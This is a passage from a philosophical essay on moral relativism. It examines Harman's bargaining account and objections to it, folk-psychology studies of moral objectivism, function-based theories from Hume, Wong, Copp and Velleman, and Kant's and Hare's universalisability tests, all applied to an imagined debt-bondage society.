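The rich household accepts the rule against harm but will not accept both rules together. This is the asymmetry that Harman wants to explain.

Lomasky objects that by the same reasoning the rich should reject even a weak duty to help, yet most people think the well-off have some duty to people in need. A possible reply is that the two sides could bargain over both rules at once, with the poor refusing to accept the rule against harm unless they also get some help. Suppose the duty to help has a fraction *s* of its full strength, and its costs and benefits shrink in proportion. With the same figures, the rich household's total is then 8 − 9*s*, so it still gains from the package whenever *s* is less than eight ninths.

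But with this reply, Harman's account doesn't determine how demanding the duty of charity would be. Every value of *s* from zero up to eight ninths leaves both households better off than they would be with no rules, so the bargain might produce a token duty or one nearly as demanding as the strict duty. Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, calls the outcome underdetermined. It depends on whether the bargainers care about anyone but themselves, what moral convictions they already hold, and who is stronger. Christopher New had pointed out that someone who is poor but strong has little to gain from a rule against harm, since he could take a weak neighbour's wealth. Harman answered that "the rich can afford armies". Lomasky accepts that wealth brings strength, but adds that numbers do too, and that the poor are usually more numerous.

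He also turns the doctor example against Harman. Rich and poor people are about equally likely to need an organ. If one death can save five people and nobody knows who will fall ill, everyone seems to gain from a rule that allows the operation. A bargaining theory should therefore predict that people would permit it, but they don't. Harman might answer with an argument he takes from Hobbes to explain the right of self-defence. People cannot now intend to let others kill them if they know that they would resist when the time came, so they cannot sincerely agree to be the patient who is killed. But this argument explains the victim's right to resist better than it explains why the surgeon may not operate.

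Newborn babies are a further problem for Harman, since they have nothing to bargain with, yet most people regard killing them as a very serious harm. He replies that people try to make their attitudes coherent, and that it is arbitrary to protect adults but not infants, or to forbid cruelty to people but not to animals. He notes that infanticide was once as acceptable as abortion had become by 1975, and thinks the pressure for coherence did much to change this. That seems plausible, but bargaining explains less of morality the more Harman relies on coherence.

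Lomasky's own explanation draws on Locke. Each person has a life to lead, and to harm people is to interfere with their leading it. People can plan their lives to avoid harming anyone because they can know in advance which acts count as harm, but they cannot plan around a strict duty to help, because others may need help at any time and in countless ways. Lomasky admits that he has only sketched this theory and has not shown it to be true, but the sketch is enough to show that relativism is not the only available explanation.

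### If the bargain was unfair

If the bondage code began as a bargain with the few families who held grain in a famine, most people would say it does not bind the weaker side. This judgment seems to rest on a moral principle that comes before any agreement and limits which agreements are binding.

Harman replies that the principle that forced agreements do not bind applies to agreement as a ritual. A handshake at gunpoint creates no duty, but that rule is itself part of what people in our society have agreed on in their intentions. If that wider agreement also condemns taking advantage of people in a very inferior position, and some members accepted parts of it only because they were in such a position, then it is incoherent and its members have a reason to change it. On this view, people can criticise an unfair bargain without appealing to anything outside it.

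The reply works only where the members happen to object to unfair bargains. If the grain-owning families never objected and the farmers stopped long ago, there is no incoherence.

Lomasky also argues that if people learned that we think harming is worse than not helping only because the rich refused to concede more, many would feel less sure that it really is worse. Lomasky finds it odd that, if morality rests on convention, uncovering the convention should weaken our confidence in the moral belief. Harman replied that only someone who already thinks relativism is false would react this way. Lomasky agrees that a convinced relativist would not be troubled, but Harman was using the intuitions of people who are not yet relativists to win them over, so he cannot fairly dismiss the intuitions that go against him. Harman said in 1975 that he was explaining this part of our morality, not endorsing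 it. This answers the charge that he was defending the rich, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to keep the belief once they know where it came from.

In *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights* (1980), Harman went further and claimed that relativism is the only plausible basis for natural rights, which he defined as rights that people have simply because they are people. Lomasky answers that rights which depend on an agreement are not natural in this sense. If every society had reason to accept some right, that reason would justify the right, and the bargaining would add nothing.

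### Harman and the bondage code

Harman discusses slavery in two imaginary societies, and his points also apply to debt-bondage. Everyone in both societies, including the slaves, accepts slavery. In the first society, other parts of the shared understanding count against it, though people may hide this from themselves with a myth that slaves are less than human. So the owners ought to free their slaves, even in relation to their own agreement. The bondage society that compensates flood victims resembles this first society. The lender's daughter is right, and since the visitor shares the principle about bad luck, he can tell the creditors that they are acting wrongly.

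In the second society, nothing in the shared understanding counts against slavery. The visitor may still say that bondage is unjust and ought not to exist. But he may not say, as he intended to, that it is wrong *of the creditors* to hold their debtors. He would be misusing moral language by the standards of Harman's 1978 paper, because he would be judging people by a morality they do not accept.

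Harman doubts that such a society is likely. Treating people differently because of the condition they were born into is somewhat arbitrary, so the owners' wish for coherent attitudes would count against slavery at least a little. Inertia and self-interest might outweigh that wish, and then the owners would have no reason to change. Slaves, unlike animals, can alter this by threatening to rebel, and a rebellion could make it rational for the owners to accept a wider agreement that includes the slaves. The same would be true of debtors who organised. This is a realistic account of the way many reforms happened, but it means that whether a creditor ought to free his debtors can depend on how much trouble they can cause.

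The creditors might ask why a demand that applies to the visitor should not apply to them. Any reason for the difference looks like a more basic principle that applies to everybody, which would make relativism false. In 1978 Harman replied that there is a reason, but not a moral one. Both sides are required only to be rational, and because they started with very different commitments, it is rational for the visitor to accept the demand but not for the creditors.

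It is also unclear whether the visitor and the creditors disagree at all. If the visitor means "wrong by our agreement" and the creditors mean "not wrong by ours", both may be right without contradicting each other. Harman accepts this in part. Two relativists who argue about cruelty to animals do mean to disagree, because each assumes that the other shares the relevant demands. If they discover that they don't, they have to stop putting the matter that way. People who believe in a single true morality do contradict each other, and Harman counts each person's judgement as right if it is right in relation to that person's own morality.

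The philosopher Stephen Stich found this use of "right" and "true" hard to follow. On one common view of truth, to call "bondage is wrong" true is just to say that bondage is wrong. Stich points out in *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?* that anyone who holds this view and thinks bondage wrong must also think the sentence true, and so cannot hold that no moral framework is truer than another. Harman replied in a note, *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, that this view of truth does not fit sentences whose truth depends on who utters them. When Jack says "I am sick", the truth of his remark depends on whether Jack is sick, not on whether Harman is. The comparison works if moral sentences resemble "I am sick", but that is the point in dispute. The note goes further than the 1975 paper by stating that no act is ever morally wrong, period, just as nothing moves except in relation to some background.

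### What ordinary people think

Part of Harman's case depends on what people find it natural to say, so evidence about ordinary moral thinking bears on it. In his note he describes a test he tried on his students. He asked them to imagine that Martians land, that nobody can harm them, and that they care nothing for human beings and have no reason whatsoever to refrain from hurting us. He then asked whether it would be wrong of the Martians to hurt us. Some students said no. Others said yes, but changed their minds when he reminded them that the Martians had no reason to refrain. A third group said they had thought he meant no *selfish* reason, and that the Martians must have a moral one. Harman takes the first two responses as signs of relativism and the third as a sign that the student is not a relativist.

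The test seems biased in his favour. Students have to assume that the Martians have no reasons of any kind, but anyone who thinks that morality gives everyone reasons should not accept that assumption. The students who changed their minds may just have been following the instructions.

Psychologists had by then found a less direct way to ask whether people think of moral rules as conventions. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues told children about a child who hits another, and about one who breaks a school rule, for example by talking out of turn. They then asked whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if there were no rule against it. Even young children tended to say that hitting would still be wrong, but that talking out of turn would be fine. Turiel concluded that children distinguish morality from convention early in life, and do not think an authority can make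 it right to hurt someone.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks that people *regard* moral rules as conventions, but less so for Harman. A teacher is only one party to the implicit agreement and cannot cancel it by giving permission, so Harman can also say that hitting would remain wrong. The question about having no rule tests his view more directly, but children may take it to be about written school rules rather than what everyone around them expects. Even if they all believed that hitting is wrong regardless of any agreement, they could be mistaken.

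In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and several colleagues questioned whether the pattern holds for harms more serious than those of the playground. They gave adults a story in which a ship's officer whips a sailor for being drunk on watch. Some participants read that this happened three centuries ago, when whipping was legal and common, and others that it happened in the present. Participants were much more likely to accept the whipping when it was set in the past. In another story, army trainers physically abuse soldiers to prepare them for capture, and people's answers depended partly on whether the trainers' superiors had allowed it. At least sometimes, then, adults seem to think that custom or authority can make it acceptable to hurt someone. The results do not show that they are relativists, because a participant might apply the same universal principle to both versions of a story and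 think, for example, that whipping was the only way to keep a ship safe in 1700.

A more direct method is to describe two people who disagree about whether an act is wrong and ask whether at most one of them can be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of this research reports that many people answer like objectivists, but a significant number do not. Answers also vary by issue, with people more likely to see a single right answer about robbery than about abortion.

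Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), reported six studies that varied who was disagreeing about a moral question. Participants tended to give objectivist answers when they considered people from their own culture, and steadily more relativist answers as the people came from more different cultures or ways of life. Joshua Knobe, one of the researchers, explained the reasoning behind the studies in the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010). Earlier work had linked relativist answers to age and to certain traits of personality and thinking. The researchers suspected that these all made people more open to other perspectives, so they tested whether getting people to consider other perspectives would change their answers.

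The result fits Harman's theory fairly well. If people judge by an agreement that they assume everyone concerned shares, they should think that when two neighbours disagree, one must be wrong, and be less sure of this when a neighbour disagrees with a stranger from far away. Their answers about neighbours would look objectivist even though they were not objectivists. Another explanation is that participants may suppose that someone from a very different culture sees a different act, perhaps a sacrifice where they see a murder. The two people would then not really disagree, and even a committed objectivist could say that both are right.

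The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that results in experimental philosophy replicate comparatively often, and that researchers have replicated some of the studies on moral objectivity. The interpretation of these findings is less settled. In *Folk moral objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021) defend the hypothesis that people are objectivists about harmful acts when they perceive an injustice in them, and they treat the 2011 result as a challenge to it. Their hypothesis predicts that people who see bondage as unjust will say that only the visitor is correct, however foreign the creditors are. The view of Sarkissian and colleagues predicts that more people will say both the visitor and the creditors could be correct as the creditors' way of life becomes stranger to them.

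## Limiting relativism by what moralities are for

On Harman's account, the content of a morality depends on what people happen to bargain for, so almost any code could hold somewhere. Other philosophers agree that people made morality but think it has a purpose, which many codes would fail to serve. If they are right, the argument from agreement to relativism fails at its third step, the claim that nobody can show a society's norm to be mistaken without appealing to another norm that holds for its members. A visitor to the bondage society could instead show that its code serves the purpose of morality badly.

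### Hume on the problem that justice solves

Hume begins *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise*, by arguing that nature has equipped human beings badly for meeting their needs. A lion needs a lot of meat but is strong enough to get it, and a sheep is weak but lives on grass. People need food, clothes and shelter, and struggle to get any of them alone. Together they can combine their strength, specialise, and help one another through bad luck.

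Two facts make living together difficult. People are selfish, and although most are also generous, they are generous mainly to their families and friends. Possessions are also scarce and easy to take. Hume contrasts possessions with the satisfactions of the mind, which nobody can take from us, and with the advantages of the body, which others can destroy but supposedly cannot use. A thief can use stolen goods as well as their owner could. Natural moral feeling does not help, because it too favours family and friends. The remedy is a convention by which people leave each other's possessions alone.

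This convention can exist without anyone promising anything. Each person sees that they benefit from respecting other people's goods if others do the same, and they make this plain to one another and act on it. Two men rowing a boat pull together in the same way. The rule gains force slowly, as people find out what happens when they break it. Hume thinks languages and money developed like this too.

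Hume's evidence that justice exists to solve this problem is that people stop needing it when the problem goes away. Close friends hold things in common, and nobody divides up the air. If people cared about everyone as much as themselves, or nature supplied all they wanted, they would never have thought of property. In *Of Justice*, from his later *Enquiry*, he proposes that public utility is "the sole origin of justice".

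Justice is therefore conventional for Hume, but it answers a need that people have everywhere. Societies might settle the details of ownership differently, but a people with no rules of property would leave a serious problem unsolved. Edmundson (1982), in *Moral Relativism and the Basis of Obligation*, argues that a convention theory like Hume's can resist relativism even about the details. In his view, morality, unlike games, has a rule about rules, which requires any difference between two societies' obligations to have an explanation consistent with both. This requirement would tend to make separate conventions merge.

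Hume's chain of reasons ends in two motives, self-interest and sympathy, neither of which is a further agreement. As with promises, people first follow the rules out of self-interest. In a large society they easily lose sight of that interest when they are tempted to cheat, but they still notice when others cheat. Even when an injustice cannot affect them, they share the victim's uneasiness through sympathy, and they call conduct that causes such uneasiness vice. They then apply the same judgement to their own conduct.

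It is less clear that Hume can condemn debt-bondage. He says every individual gains from the system of justice, but only compared with a solitary, savage life, which he thinks infinitely worse than the worst position in any society. The farmer who lost his liberty over a loan of seed corn may be better off than a solitary savage but still much worse off than he would be under other rules. Hume also overlooks bondage when he says that nobody profits by taking the advantages of another person's body. The lender gets nine years' use of the farmer's strength.

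The visitor can make a better case by appealing to sympathy. Anyone who attends to the farmer's misery, including the creditors, will share it to some extent. But Hume admits that sympathy is too weak to control our passions, though strong enough to produce approval and blame. So the creditors might come to disapprove of what they are doing and still carry on.

### Wong: several true moralities, but not all of them

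David Wong has developed the idea that morality has a function into a form of relativism. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), he argues that there is a "bounded plurality" of true or most justified moralities. (He adds "most justified" in case moralities, like orders, cannot be true or false.) He rejects both the view that only one morality is true and the view that every society's morality is true.

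Wong thinks morality has two functions. Between people, it promotes and regulates cooperation without relying on force. Within each person, it brings some order to conflicting motives, such as self-interest and concern for others. In *the pluralist*, an interview with Richard Marshall, he compares moralities to bridges. Bridges exist only because people wanted to cross rivers and valleys, but nobody can design a good one on a whim, because it has to get people across and the available materials limit how it can do so. Morality's materials are human beings, with the motives most of them are born with.

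Wong uses the functions and the materials to derive constraints that every adequate morality must meet. One is a norm of reciprocity, which requires returning good for good. People often have to give something up to cooperate, and self-interest is too strong for a morality to depend on pure altruism, so they need to be able to expect a return. Another constraint is what he calls justifiability to the governed. Morality evolved as a way to get people to cooperate largely voluntarily, so they must be able to accept it without being forced or deceived. A society therefore cannot justify subordinating some people's interests by falsely claiming, for example, that their race is naturally inferior.

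Another constraint is accommodation, a willingness to stay on constructive terms with people despite serious moral disagreement. Even people who share values rank and interpret them differently, so they could hardly cooperate if they had to agree about everything first. Wong's book *Natural Moralities* (2006) adds the constraint that an adequate morality must leave room for special duties to family and others close to us. This is because people need a fairly secure sense of who they are to set priorities and act on them, and they get it largely from those who bring them up.

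More than one morality can meet these constraints. In *What Is the Nature of Morality?*, Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong compare a Confucian community that gives priority to harmonious relationships with one that gives priority to individual rights and autonomy. Both can meet their members' needs and coordinate what they do. But neither community could add the other's priorities to its own, because a morality that ruled nothing out would not guide anyone. If the two communities disagree about whether an adult son may move abroad against his parents' wishes, for example, each may be right by its own priorities, and there may be no further fact that shows either is mistaken.

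Wong argues that there are several true moralities by appealing to what he calls moral ambivalence. People sometimes see that someone who disagrees with them on a moral question is being reasonable, and lose confidence that their own answer is uniquely right. Wong thinks his view best explains this. In a 2007 review of *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christopher Gowans doubts that many people feel such ambivalence unless they already lean towards Wong's conclusion. He thinks Wong's stronger argument is that human nature limits what could fulfil morality's functions but leaves more than one possibility.

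Even that argument may not establish relativism. A universalist can say that the general principles of a single true morality permit several ways of life or require different things in different circumstances. Wong replies that each morality also has local criteria, which express priorities that could have been different. His reply does not seem decisive, because the universalist can count a community's priorities among its circumstances.

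Wong's view gives far more grounds for criticising debt-bondage than Harman's does. If the creditors defend it by falsely claiming that debtors are naturally idle, they violate the requirement that a morality be justifiable to the governed. Nine years of work is also badly out of proportion to a loan of seed corn, and neighbours who drag runaways home are using force where a morality should secure willing cooperation. The visitor can make these criticisms to the creditors whatever they have agreed on.

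The case is harder if the creditors tell no lies. They might say that without the threat of bondage nobody would lend to poor farmers and more people would starve, and that debtors know the terms. If this were true and debtors freely accepted the code, it might meet Wong's constraints. The visitor could still condemn the code by a morality that gives liberty higher priority, but could not say that the creditors' morality was false.

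Where the constraints don't settle a moral question, Wong faces the relativist's usual problem with people who belong to several groups. In *Natural Moralities*, he holds that the norms a group accepts determine which moral statements are true for its members. Gowans objects that this gives no clear answer for Confucian families in the individualistic United States, for example. In the interview with Marshall, Wong denies that belonging to a group makes people subject to a morality. He says they learn moral concepts from many sources and each combine them differently. This is realistic, but it comes close to giving each person a separate moral truth, which Gowans thinks Wong plainly wants to avoid.

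### Copp: the code a society needs

David Copp applies the idea of a function to whole societies. In *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), he argued that a moral code is justified for a society if and only if the society would be rational to choose it over any other code. *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* explains and revises this theory in reply to the philosopher David Braybrooke.

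Copp distinguishes a moral standard, such as the command "Do not torture anyone!", from a moral proposition, such as "Torture is wrong." Commands are neither true nor false, but a moral proposition is true if the corresponding standard has the right kind of status. A standard of etiquette may get this status largely from custom. For example, wearing a hat indoors is rude where people have a rule against it. A moral standard has the right status only if it belongs to the code that would best enable the society to meet its needs, so custom alone is not enough.

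The society's choice is hypothetical, so nobody has to have made it. In Copp's example, the members of a society firmly believe that birth control is wrong. They are mistaken if a code that permits it would serve their society better, even if they are unlikely to change their minds soon. Copp is therefore a relativist without being a conventionalist. He compares wrongness to weight, which depends on the gravitational field an object is in. An act can be wrong relative to one society and not another, but its wrongness depends on the society's needs and circumstances, not on the code its members have adopted.

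Copp expects justified codes to have a lot in common because he thinks all societies have the same basic needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these include maintaining the population and a system of cooperation from one generation to the next. A justified code would also help individuals meet their needs for survival, self-respect and friendship. A society's values can make some difference too, but Copp excludes its moral values, which is sensible because a code could otherwise help to justify itself. In *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, he argues that his theory, despite its relativism, allows some acts to be wrong without qualification.

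Copp's original theory had a regress of its own. If the justified code is the one it would be rational to choose, something has to justify the standard of rational choice, and then perhaps something has to justify that. In 1995 he argued that this regress was harmless. He later accepted a suggestion from Braybrooke and Richmond Campbell and dropped rational choice from the theory. In the revised version, a code is justified for a society when it would serve the society's needs and its non-moral values better than the alternatives would, so the chain of reasons stops at a fact about needs.

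On this view, the dispute over debt-bondage is partly empirical. The society already compensates people who lose their houses in floods, so it could perhaps insure farmers against bad harvests and still have a supply of credit. If that would meet its needs better, bondage is wrong there. In that case the lender's daughter, who condemns it, is right even if nobody agrees with her, and she needs no support from her society's own principles.

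But a society might meet its needs well while a minority suffers. Slaveholding societies have maintained their populations and institutions for centuries. Copp holds that a society can meet its own needs only if it enables its members to meet theirs. This helps answer the objection if it applies to every member. If it applies only to most of them, the needs of the creditors and their customers could outweigh the farmer's need for self-respect. And in a country so poor that lending really would stop without bondage, the creditors could be right.

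### Velleman: being intelligible to one another

In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2015), Velleman considers the objection that a statement about a society's code only reports the code and cannot guide anyone. He notes that Paul Boghossian has pressed this objection against relativists, who treat local mores (a community's settled ways of living) as moral norms.

Velleman answers by developing the relativist reply that members can tell one another what is right "for us". In his example, he is walking down Fifth Avenue in New York and asks the way to Washington Square. The direction "straight ahead" guides him even if he believes he is the novelist Edith Wharton and the year is 1920. "Straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on New Year's Day, 2020" states the same fact, but it is useless to him unless he knows who he is and what the date and time are. Directions guide people by leaving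 their point of view unstated. Similarly, one creditor can guide another by saying "bondage is permissible" and leaving "for us" unspoken, though an anthropologist could report the same fact without guiding anyone.

This explains how a fact about mores could guide people, but not what gives that fact weight as a reason. Velleman compares reasons to rocks, which have weight only where there is gravity. He suggests that reasons get their weight from our drive to live among other people, which requires us to understand them and make ourselves understood. We have to interpret each other quickly, so we assume that others mostly believe and want what we do, and we try to fit the same assumption when they make it about us. People would soon stop dealing with someone who laughed at manhole covers. Communities therefore converge on shared ways of thinking, feeling and acting.

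In a community that admires the rich, for instance, someone's wealth is a reason to admire them. A dissenter can argue that people there admire the wrong sort of person, but the argument must ultimately appeal to some attitude the others share. Otherwise, Velleman thinks, the dissenter may go on feeling differently but cannot justify doing so.

Velleman too thinks that human nature limits which moralities are possible. Everyone dislikes pain and separation, and people cannot easily converge on attitudes that clash with such feelings. Coordination also favours arrangements that benefit both sides. Velleman returns to Hume's rowers, who have to pull equally hard or the boat will go round in circles, whereas one rider on a tandem bicycle can ease off and let the other do the work. He concludes that every community's way of life will be recognisably moral, though it may be appallingly misguided.

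The lender and the farmer are more like the cyclists, since the lender can rest while the farmer works. Velleman's reason for expecting mutual benefit is therefore weakest where one side has power over the other, which is where the visitor most needs that reason.

Velleman allows that one way of life can be more advanced than another if it better helps people make sense of themselves and each other. Yet even a more advanced community cannot give reasons to people who live differently. The visitor can tell the creditors that they have reason to free their debtors only if the creditors' own way of life contains that reason, as it does if they already believe that people should not suffer for bad luck. If they don't, the visitor can only explain how people live at home, listen to the creditors, and hope that both sides learn something. Velleman's view therefore gives the visitor less basis for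 criticizing the creditors than Wong's or Copp's does.

Velleman's view does not fully support the creditors either, because it holds that people can understand someone who breaks a convention if they can see a strong motive for doing so. Everyone can see why the farmer would run away from nine years of forced labour. The drive to be intelligible therefore gives him little reason to stay, even if it gives the lender some reason to act as lenders there usually do.

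### Whether a function can bind anyone

Even if the visitor convinces the creditors that bondage makes their society cooperate less well, they can still ask why they ought to have a code that promotes cooperation. If the visitor says that every morality ought to serve its function, this is itself a norm, and it applies to the creditors whether or not they have agreed to it. So at least one norm is not conventional, and the creditors can ask what justifies it. The visitor might instead say only that moralities have the function of promoting cooperation, as hearts have the function of pumping blood. But then it is unclear why the creditors should care, since some things, such as thumbscrews, have a function that nobody ought to help them serve.

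Hume would accept that he is only describing. In *Naturalizing Ethics*, Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong take his remark that writers on morals slide from "is" to "ought" without explanation to mean only that no normative conclusion follows from non-normative premises alone. They point out that he then spends hundreds of pages on normative questions. On Hume's account, justice has authority for people who feel its usefulness and sympathise with those whom injustice hurts. This explains why nearly everyone treats justice as binding, but it offers a creditor who feels no sympathy and benefits from the system nothing more than the information that others will blame him.

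Wong replies that moral norms depend on aims that individuals are not free to drop. Flanagan and colleagues accept that such norms have the form "If you want to secure social cooperation, then you ought to …". Human nature supplies the aim, so the norm is internal to the motives of the species but external to any individual. In *Constructing Normative Objectivity in Ethics*, Wong (2007) accordingly argues that people can have a reason to comply with morality even if it doesn't serve desires they already have, because learning moral reasons helps to shape their desires in the first place. In their reply to critics, he and his co-authors add that natural facts help to justify norms but cannot justify them alone, since people always justify norms from within some normative framework.

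This is a good answer to anyone who thinks morality must bind every rational being or else bind nobody, but it is weaker against the comfortable creditor. Societies teach their members to care about cooperation because most human beings need it, but a creditor who was never successfully taught to care can ask why the needs of his species are a reason for *him*. The appeal to human nature is also open to dispute. Gowans observes that, according to Mahayana Buddhism, everyone can in principle overcome self-interest completely, in which case reciprocity would compensate for a weakness that people can outgrow.

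Copp denies that anything is missing. He says that a code has moral authority because it enables people to live together and flourish, and that explaining this explains its authority. The creditor may ask whether it is rational for him to be moral, but that question is about how moral standards relate to rational ones. Morality does not have to meet the standards of rationality to have authority, any more than rationality has to meet the standards of morality. Copp calls this a "dogmatic and oversimplified statement" of his position and refers to subtler versions elsewhere.

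The reply avoids the dilemma if "wrong" means, or amounts to, "forbidden by the code that best serves the society's needs". There is then no need for a further norm requiring codes to serve needs. A relativist can make the same move by saying that duty consists in agreement, and it has the same weakness in both cases. The creditors could propose that "wrong" amounts to "forbidden by the code that best protects property", and Copp would need a reason to prefer his proposal to theirs. He can point out that his fits better with what people generally use morality for, but this is again a description.

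Velleman would say that the creditors' question makes no sense if they want a reason that holds from no point of view, just as it makes no sense to ask for directions to Washington Square that do not start from anywhere. He accepts that some norms, such as being charitable in interpreting others, hold in every community. But he calls them ubiquitous, not universal, because they hold separately within each point of view, and he denies that any of them is a moral norm. He also argues that he has not picked the drive for mutual understanding at random, because we interpret what people do by looking for their reasons. This stops the regress without a universal norm. It also means that people without the drive have no reasons at all, and that a creditor who makes perfect sense to his neighbours has satisfied the drive.

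How Wong and Copp judge bondage also depends on how they describe morality's function. If morality exists only to keep people cooperating, a stable bondage society may serve it well. Bondage looks much worse once Wong specifies that the cooperation must be largely voluntary, or Copp specifies that people must be able to flourish. The creditors could object that their own code has always worked partly by fear, and that its purpose is to keep debtors obedient. Wong can answer that prisons secure obedience too, and that morality evolved as something different. He may well be right about the history, but the creditors can still ask why it matters whether their code counts as a morality in his sense.

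## Requiring moral judgements to be universal: Kant, Hare and Mackie

Creditors who do not care whether their code serves the function of morality may still want to avoid contradicting themselves. Some philosophers have therefore tried to criticise moral codes by appealing to consistency. They hold that anyone who judges an act right or wrong must judge every act with the same general features the same way, no matter who does it. This requirement is called universalisability. If it is a rule of logic, the visitor can use it against the bondage code without relying on any norm that the creditors have not agreed on, and the third step of the argument for relativism fails. The regress would also stop there, because a rule of logic is not another moral norm.

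### Kant and the false promise

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the rule a person acts on, such as "I will do this in order to achieve that". In an example from Kant's *Groundwork*, a man needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay the loan, though he knows he never will. Kant allows that the lie might suit the man's interests for the rest of his life, but asks whether it is right.

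To find out, the man has to imagine that everyone in need of money does the same. Nobody would then believe a promise to repay, so he could not get money by a false promise, as he intends to. He therefore cannot consistently will both his own act and the universal law.

Kant also thinks that some maxims could be universal laws even though nobody could consistently will them to be. A world in which people never help each other is possible, but anyone who wills it also wills that nobody help him, and he will sometimes need help. Kant calls the duties from this second test broader than strict duties, such as the duty not to make false promises, because they leave people some choice about how much to do.

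In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) compares several accounts of what the contradiction is. On the logical account, false promises become inconceivable when everyone makes them, because the practice of promising dies out. On the practical account, which she defends, the man who makes a false promise defeats his own purpose. The two accounts hardly differ over promises, but they do differ over violence. Killing would still be possible if everyone killed their rivals for jobs, so there is no logical contradiction. There may be a practical one, because a man who kills to get a job also wants to keep it, and if everyone used his method he would be the next victim. Korsgaard admits that this does not work for someone who kills from hatred or revenge and wants only the immediate result.

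### Whether the test assumes the institution

In an essay of 1803, the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel attacked a similar example of Kant's, in which a man considers keeping a deposit that somebody has left with him. Kant argues that if everyone did this there would be no deposits. Hegel replied that a world without deposits is not contradictory. It conflicts only with a world that has them, and Kant had assumed that people should have deposits, and property in general. Hegel thought the interesting question was why there should be property, which Kant had not answered. The same objection applies to promising.

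Korsgaard answers that the contradiction lies in what the man wills, not in the world without deposits. He plans to use the system of deposits to get what he wants, and he also wills a world in which that system would not exist. Kant does not have to assume that everybody wants deposits to exist, because this man clearly does.

This reply defends Kant's example well, but it doesn't answer Hegel's question about property. That matters for the bondage code, under which a lender's maxim might be "When a debtor cannot pay, I will hold him until he has worked off the debt, so as to recover my loan." Creditors in his society already act on this maxim routinely, and it works, so it passes Kant's test. A farmer who borrows seed corn and intends to run away has a maxim that fails, because his trick depends on most debtors staying. The test therefore rules out cheating on a convention, whether or not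 the convention is just.

The visitor might do better with Kant's second test. Korsgaard suggests that every will may have certain purposes, such as being free to adopt and pursue new ends. A lender who wills that all defaulting debtors lose their freedom wills that he lose his own if he is ever unable to pay. But Korsgaard offers this only as a sketch. Kant also connects this test with broader duties, whereas a duty not to hold people in bondage ought to be strict. She thinks that Kant's principle of treating humanity as an end, and never merely as a means, handles the hardest cases more easily. The visitor could use it against bondage, though the creditors could ask why they should value human beings in that way.

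The dispute over Hegel's objection continues. Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous*, compares the two sides to heavyweight boxers who keep exchanging punches without a knock-out. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, reports an overwhelming consensus that Kant's formula fails as a procedure for deciding which acts are right. *Why positive duties cannot be derived from Kant's Formula of Universal Law* argues that Hegel was at least half right, because the formula cannot yield duties to do things, even if it can yield duties not to do them. Even Ring (1993), who defends Kant's test, suggests in *Towards an Adequate Theory of Universalizability* that it mostly supports rules few people dispute and so gives little help with difficult dilemmas. That is a serious limit here, since the visitor and the creditors are disputing a rule.

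### What "ought" commits a speaker to

Ring distinguishes two ways of asking whether someone can will a universal law. Kant looks for a contradiction in the law itself. R. M. Hare (1919–2002), an Oxford philosopher, looks for any case, real or imagined, in which the person could not accept the law being applied. Hare had been a prisoner of war for three and a half years, part of that time as a forced labourer on the railway from Siam to Burma.

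Hare began from the meaning of "ought" in moral judgements. He made two claims about it, which together give his theory its name, universal prescriptivism.

One claim is that moral judgements are prescriptive, meaning that they entail at least one imperative. On this view, anyone who sincerely agrees that he ought to do something is telling himself to do it. In *Hare's Error*, Gale quotes an example about hotels. Someone can sincerely agree that a hotel faces the sea and still choose another, perhaps because he dislikes looking at the sea. But if he says it is the better hotel and then picks the one across the road at the same price, he did not really think it better.

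The other claim is that moral judgements are universalisable. People contradict themselves if they admit that two situations are identical in their general features but judge them differently. A universal principle need not be simple. "Never kill people" and "Never kill people except in self-defence" are equally universal, although the second is more specific. The creditors can therefore make their code as detailed as they like, so long as it does not depend on names.

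Hare thought his account avoided a problem with theories on which moral words describe facts. In *Objective Prescriptions*, he imagines one society that calls policies right when they increase total wealth, and another that calls them right when they divide wealth equally. If "right" means whatever people apply it to, the societies have two different words that happen to sound the same, so they cannot disagree. Harman's relativism has much the same result for the visitor and the creditors. On Hare's view they do disagree, because the visitor is telling people not to do what the creditors are telling them to do.

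He also doubts that appealing to human needs would settle such disputes. A statement that someone needs something is incomplete until we say what they need it for, such as survival or having some fun in life. This is a difficulty for Copp, who has to say which needs a society's code should serve before he can say which code is justified.

Neither side of a moral disagreement is right merely because it prescribes something different. According to the New World Encyclopedia's *R. M. Hare*, Hare accepted that people's reasons for moral statements vary between cultures, and that this alone would lead to relativism. He thought people could get beyond relativism by having to universalise their prescriptions, which he expected of all cultures that share a moral language.

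### The creditor who is also a debtor

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare applied his theory to a case very close to debt-bondage. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to have their debtors imprisoned. Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, follows the argument through:

1. B considers the judgement "I ought to put A into prison, because he will not pay me."
2. Since the judgement is universalisable, B must also accept that anyone in his position ought to imprison a debtor who does not pay.
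3. C is in that position, so B must accept "C ought to put me into prison."
4. Since this judgement is prescriptive, B must accept "Let C put me into prison."
5. B does not want to go to prison and cannot sincerely say this.
6. So B cannot say that he ought to put A into prison.

In Hare's argument, B's dislike of prison only prevents him from accepting the prescription in step 4. He then cannot consistently accept the judgement that entails it. Hare is not arguing that imprisoning A is wrong because B would dislike being imprisoned. That would be an attempt to get an "ought" from a fact about B's feelings.

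The argument does not require B to fear C, or even C to exist. B only has to consider a case just like the real one, except that he is the debtor. Hare says we should ask B what he says now about being treated that way. If we asked what he *would* say in A's place, he could answer that those would be A's opinions and not his.

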